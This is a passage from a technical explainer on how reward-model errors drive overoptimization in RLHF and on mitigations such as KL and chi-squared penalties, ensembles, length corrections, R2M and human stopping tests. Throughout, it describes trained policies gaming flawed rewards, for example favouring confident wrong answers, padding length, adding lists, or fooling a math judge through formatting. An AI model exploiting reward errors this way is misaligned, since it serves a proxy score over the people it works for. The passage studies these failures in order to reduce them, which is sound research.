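| Proxy, all comparisons on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a proxy beat training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward under the proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

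After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models (the five proxies and the compressed copy). Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation is partly a product of the design, because one of the six was built to be accurate and slow. Variance alone isn't enough either. When they trained several policies with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward. The best of the four differed from policy to policy.

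### Which errors change the policy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) uses the same slope, π(y) × (r(y) − V), to sort individual reward errors. Training pushes a response y up only if its reward r(y) is above the policy's current average V, and the push is stronger the more often the policy already writes y. In a real network, responses share parameters, so pushing one also moves similar ones. The full formula therefore adds a term for every other response, weighted by its similarity to y.

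An error on a response that scores below the average, V, is usually harmless. If V is 0.5, it hardly matters whether the reward model gives a bad response 0.3 or −0.6. The policy moves away from the response in both cases, and V only rises during training, so the response stays below average. The exception is when the best response gets a below-average score. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect at first, because the effect is multiplied by the response's probability, π(y).

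The familiar harmful error is giving a bad response the top score, as when Q scored the confident mistake higher. Shang and colleagues add that a bad response with only a decent score can also do harm if the policy writes it often, because the policy can then get stuck on it for a long time before finding anything better.

The same mechanism makes some errors helpful. Take a policy with three responses, and let the reward model be exactly right.

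| Response | Starting share | True reward | Push on the logit with true scores | Push if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1.0 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Bad | 45% | −1.0 | −0.45 | −0.045 |

With true scores, V starts at 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0. The mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's because the policy writes it ten times as often. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mediocre response reaches a probability of 95% after about 120 steps, while the best one has dropped to about 2%. By then nearly every response scores about 0.8, so the variance is very small, and the best response needs more than 5,000 steps to reach 90%.

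If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, V starts at −0.9 and only the best response scores above it. The best response then reaches a 90% share in about 130 steps. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved has no upper limit as the best response's starting share shrinks.

This result can reverse when the mediocre response is much like the best one, such as a rough version of the same answer. Rewarding it then also makes the best one more likely, and scoring it low would do harm. If rewarding the mediocre response instead makes the best one less likely, the policy may never reach the best response.

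The researchers tested the idea on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, with prompts that contained two rules. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When each rule earned half a point, the policy learned only the easier one. When only responses that obeyed both rules were rewarded, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit is therefore risky when success is rare at the start. For some other pairs, the policy learned both rules with partial credit but not with the strict reward.

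### A test that forgives harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used part of this theory to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a misranked comparison as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. For example, if the policy averages 0.5 and the reward model gives the preferred response 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3, the misranking lowers ordinary accuracy but not harm-aware accuracy.

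They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Their published results give these rank correlations between each metric and the gain in true reward:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.11 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion (base) | 0.34 | 0.34 |

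The new metric helped for the two Llama policies but barely helped for the others. For Qwen3, the two metrics were almost identical, probably because a base model's responses have such a low average score that few rejected responses fall below that average. Giving more weight to responses that the policy is likely to write didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts predicted the gains much worse than accuracy on the training prompts did.

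The gains themselves show why any single ranking of reward models struggles. They are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 84.1 | 0.238 | 0.362 | 0.213 | 2.179 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 39.0 | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma, 2 billion | 30.6 | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

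Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2's worked best for OLMo but very badly for the smaller Llama. When a GPT model compared that Llama's responses from before and after training, it preferred the later ones less than 1% of the time. Neither metric predicted this failure, and the reward model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8% in both cases, higher than Skywork's 79.6%.

These results also qualify the finding about lineage. None of the 13 reward models was built from OLMo, but all of them improved the OLMo policy. Some of the gains may reflect ArmoRM's biases, as with any gold reward model. The trends were similar when Skywork's model served as the gold reward model or a GPT model judged the policies.

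### Rare responses and longer training

Errors on improbable responses are harmless when training is short, but longer training can move the policy toward responses it would once almost never have written, which is largely how overoptimization happens. Shang and colleagues' guarantee, which is very cautious, covers a limited time T, and the starting probability it allows for misjudged responses shrinks exponentially as T grows. For the policy to stay within one percentage point of where the true reward would have taken it, that probability may need to be below about one in 2 million when T is 1 (ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1). Each further unit of time divides this limit by about 22,000.

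Suppose a worthless response starts with a probability of 0.1% and the reward model scores it 1, while a great many others all score 0. In the simple model with one logit per response, its probability takes about 9,000 steps to climb from 0.1% to 1%, but only about 1,100 more to reach 50%, so the error stays hidden for most of the run. This delay fits the curves Gao and colleagues measured, in which the true reward rises for a while before it falls. A KL penalty changes where training ends, but may not change it enough: with β = 0.1, the best policy would still give this response a probability of 96%. Best-of-n with 1,000 responses would usually run into the same error immediately.

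How much the helpful errors help also depends on the length of training. They speed up progress toward a good policy, but training on the true reward would eventually produce one without them. With longer training, the speedup matters less and the rare errors do more harm.

A test before training is unlikely to find those rare errors. Shang and colleagues estimated each policy's average score from 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. Such a sample would almost certainly miss a kind of response that the policy writes once in a million times, yet that kind of response could still dominate after enough training. To catch it, a team has to repeat the test on new responses as the policy changes, with labels that don't come from the reward model.

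## Ways to limit the damage from reward errors

Tests before training miss many of a reward model's errors, so developers also try to limit the harm those errors do. They can restrict how far training moves the policy, combine several reward models, correct known biases, update the reward model during training, or use the result of an automated check where one exists.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

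The KL penalty targets errors on responses unlike those annotators compared. It leaves the reward model as it is and makes unfamiliar responses more expensive. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the algorithm usually charges the penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the end:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β Σ ln[π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the t-th token, y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole response. Suppose training makes each of a response's 100 tokens 1.5 times as likely as before. The logarithms add up to 100 × ln 1.5 = 40.5, so the penalty is 0.81 with β = 0.02 and 8.1 with β = 0.2. If the reward model scores this response 3 points above the usual ones, the response has a net gain of about 2.2 points under the weaker penalty and a net loss of about 5.1 under the stronger one.

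The next table shows where the best policy under the penalty ends up if the proxy reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The last column uses the earlier invented curve for reinforcement learning, which peaks at 54.6 nats.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 1.48 |
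| 0.05 | 200 | 20 | 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 312.5 | 25 | 0.45 |

A team can't tell from the proxy column that 0.1 is the best of these settings, so it needs another measure of quality to choose β. With such a measure, it could instead train without a penalty and stop at about 50 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. Later results are somewhat more favorable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar setup with smaller open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With a single reward model, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization, but the final policy was considerably worse than one trained with a weaker penalty.

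Some teams now leave the penalty out when a program computes the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn that this is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. A very small penalty can also steady training. Chang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 when they trained Rufus-Air to search the web. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12. With it, entropy rose only to 0.94.

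*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximizes the same faulty score, only within a smaller range.

KL divergence can also be the wrong measure of distance. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising one-in-a-billion responses to a 1% share cost only 0.15 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

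χ² = Σ π(y|x)² / π₀(y|x) − 1

For the same change, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.01² / 10⁻⁹ = 100,000, so even a tiny coefficient would rule the change out. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that a chi-squared penalty often led to higher true reward than a KL penalty in benchmark environments for reward hacking, and depended less on the choice of coefficient. Capping the reward for every response is a simpler way to protect against rare, enormous scores, since Kwa and colleagues note that their worst case can't occur with a bounded reward.

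Ackermann and colleagues argue that a policy exploiting a reward error often sits on a sharp peak, where small changes to the policy would greatly lower the score. For example, a wrong answer may fool a judge only in a particular format. Their method, gradient regularization, penalizes the squared length of the policy's gradient, which steers training toward flatter regions. It needs an extra gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters. In their experiments, it gave higher win rates than a KL penalty in RLHF and stopped a small model from fooling the judge of its math answers. But they don't show that it avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong. A general preference for long responses could well produce such a region, because nearby long responses would all score highly.

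### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can use an ensemble of reward models to limit errors that differ from one model to the next. They train several models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, score each response with all of them, and combine the scores. The simplest rule is to take the mean. Pessimistic rules take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, so that a response gets a lower score when the models disagree about it.

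| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B: fools one model | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 3.5, 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| C: fools all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks B above A, and both pessimistic rules correct this. All three rules put C first.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with five-member ensembles and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n and noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, while averaging the members' scores did. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of the coefficient required with a single reward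 model, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models or more comparisons.

These results probably overstate the benefit of ensembles, because the researchers flipped labels at random, and random mistakes don't push every model toward the same error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons instead. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each reward model can shift all its scores for that prompt by a different constant. Taking the lowest score across models would then be meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

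In one study, researchers pretrained five language models of each size from scratch, differing only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times. Within each size, the 25 reward models had almost the same ranking accuracy, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from different runs.

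Reinforcement learning still exploited the errors that all members of the ensemble shared. In the helpfulness comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After training on the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them less to get wrong. This probably happened because the policy had moved to responses far from the training data, where every member extrapolated in the same way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's members share a bias, adding more members leads to the policy that is best under that bias.

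Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If J models have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has a variance of

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If each reward model's error has variance σ², the average of five models with independent errors has an error variance of 0.2σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and adding models can't bring it below 0.5σ². In one test, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

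They also had ensembles pick from 32 responses to each of a set of grade-school math problems. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. No rule for combining the models' scores clearly beat the plain mean, which picked a correct response for 10% of the problems, though about 37% had at least one correct response among the 32. This was a single task with a very weak policy, so it doesn't settle which rule is best.

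Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for the reward to use when the score r is uncertain:

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

E is the average over the models. The formula approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance times 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient for β, so a team wouldn't have to tune another number. But with InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the normal-distribution version multiplies the variance by 25 and gives response B a reward of about −29, far below all five of its scores, while the exact formula gives 0.63. The paper is theoretical and includes no training runs.

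An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by putting three scoring layers on one shared network, and reports less overoptimization than with a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce computation, such as giving each member a small set of extra parameters or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Members that share a network also share its pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this removes much of the diversity an ensemble needs.

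### Correcting a known bias

If a developer already knows that a reward model favors long responses, the easiest correction is to subtract a penalty for length. A penalty proportional to length doesn't fix the earlier example, where a response L hundred words longer than usual had a proxy reward of L and a true reward of L − L²/8, which is highest at L = 4. Subtracting cL from the proxy reward leaves (1 − c)L, so the longest response still scores highest if c is below 1, and the shortest does if c is above 1. A penalty of 2 points per hundred words that starts only at L = 4 puts the peak in the right place, but the developer has to know that the right length is 400 extra words, and this will differ for other prompts.

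For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used a linear penalty that lowers the score of an overlong response only when the score is positive. They report no matching run without the penalty, so its effect is unclear. Reward model scores also have no natural zero, so whether a long response loses points may depend partly on its prompt. Their reward model gave preferred responses an average score of 17.1 on a set of arena votes and −4.2 on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons.

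Developers can also give the reward model two scoring layers, one for length and one for quality. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the comparisons, pushes the length score to follow length, and discourages any correlation between length and the quality score. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score. However, longer responses are sometimes better because they are more complete, and the quality score may be too low for them.

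A third correction changes the training data. For example, a developer can use a program or language model to pad a good response with repetition, then add both versions to the training set with the original marked as better. If a feature should make no difference, the developer can add a pair that differs only in that feature twice, with opposite labels, so that the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Nvidia's off-topic comparisons used a related method to correct for polish.

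These corrections need no new human labels and little computation, but they work only on biases that someone has noticed. The habit of writing lists would have been hard to predict, since lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected responses.

### A reward model that follows the policy

Fresh comparisons keep a reward model up to date, but collecting them takes money and time. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a way to update the model without them. An ordinary reward model receives only the text. Their method, R2M, also gives it the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the policy computes at each token, which change as the policy learns.

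For each response, an added attention layer picks out relevant information from the policy's hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the text. At the start of training, the score depends only on the reward model's representation, and the policy's hidden states gradually gain influence.

After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring sampled responses for each prompt and treats them as a new comparison. It trains only the attention layer and the scoring layer on these pairs, which adds little computation. Late in training, the policy's responses become so alike that they score almost the same, so R2M adds a loss term that widens the gaps between scores.

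The next table compares versions of the reward model, all used with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The chat results are length-corrected win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. The summary results are plain win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward model | Chat | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
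| Ordinary, with more training on labeled comparisons | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary, scoring layer updated on its own choices | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to contribute, since the chat result fell to 25.4% when the researchers replaced them with random noise. R2M's ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons ended at 77% to 79%, compared with 72% for the frozen model, and the policy's chat responses were about 8% shorter.

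Surprisingly, a reward model gets better by training on its own choices, even though these contain no new information about what people want. If it already gives flattering responses the highest scores, training on its new comparisons will strengthen that preference. R2M may therefore help a reward model apply what it has learned to new responses, but it can't detect errors in what the model learned. The researchers didn't track a true reward during training. Their claim that R2M resists overoptimization is based on final benchmark scores and on the policy reaching higher rewards further from its starting point. The rewards are weak evidence because R2M itself assigns them.

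### Mixed rewards and a human stopping test

Where a program can check answers, its check can replace the learned reward, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. If the two rewards are added together on one prompt, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the reward model adds a score for style. A correct answer with a style score of 0.2 gets 1.2, but a wrong one with a style score of 1.5 gets 1.5. Giving style points only to correct answers avoids this. Policies can also exploit rewards computed by programs. Math rewards often include points for putting the answer in the right format, and Ackermann and colleagues found that policies can concentrate on the format at the expense of the answer.

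Chang and colleagues trained with the rewards in separate stages, using the learned reward last. The last stage can still undo earlier gains because every stage changes the same parameters, so they kept testing other skills during it.

A team can use human judgments to decide when to stop training. At regular intervals, annotators compare the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version, and the team keeps the last version that showed an improvement. With 400 judgments, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the test can detect a change of roughly 5 points. Testing ten versions takes 4,000 judgments, or about $40,000 at the $10 per judgment estimated earlier for generalists. The peak in true reward is often broad, so a test this coarse may be good enough.

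A language model is a cheaper evaluator, but it shouldn't be trained on the same comparisons as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, and the one trained on the reward models' data detected less reward hacking than the one that wasn't.

| Method | Errors it targets | New human labels | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Those far from the starting policy | None, except to choose β | One pass through the starting policy per response |
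| Gradient regularization | Sharp peaks in the score | None | A second gradient per update |
| Ensemble of five | Those that differ between models | None | Five reward models |
| Bias corrections | Those someone has noticed | None | Very little |
| R2M | Those caused by changes in the policy | None | A small update at each step |
| Verifiable reward | Wrong answers that a program can catch | None, but needs known answers or tests | Running the program |
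| Human stopping test | Those that evaluators can see | Hundreds per version tested | None |

### Errors that everyone shares

None of these methods reliably corrects an error that annotators share. Suppose nearly all annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Every member of an ensemble then learns this preference, and because the members agree, a pessimistic rule subtracts almost nothing from the reward. A KL penalty only slows the policy's move toward confident answers. R2M trains on the same preference again. If the people who run the stopping test resemble the annotators, they will approve of the result. A verifiable reward would catch the error, but only on questions whose answers a program can check.

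Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its models share. If every model adds the same amount to a response's score, the scores look the same as they would if the response were that much better. Detecting the error requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. One outside measure isn't enough to determine the error's size, because the measure's own mistakes look the same as the shared error, but two are enough if their mistakes are independent.

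This is hard in practice. With 80 pairs of math responses, the margin of error was so wide that the guarantee was useless, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Open-ended requests are harder still, since no program can supply one of the measures. When they compared two outside reward models from different families, the scores correlated at 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.
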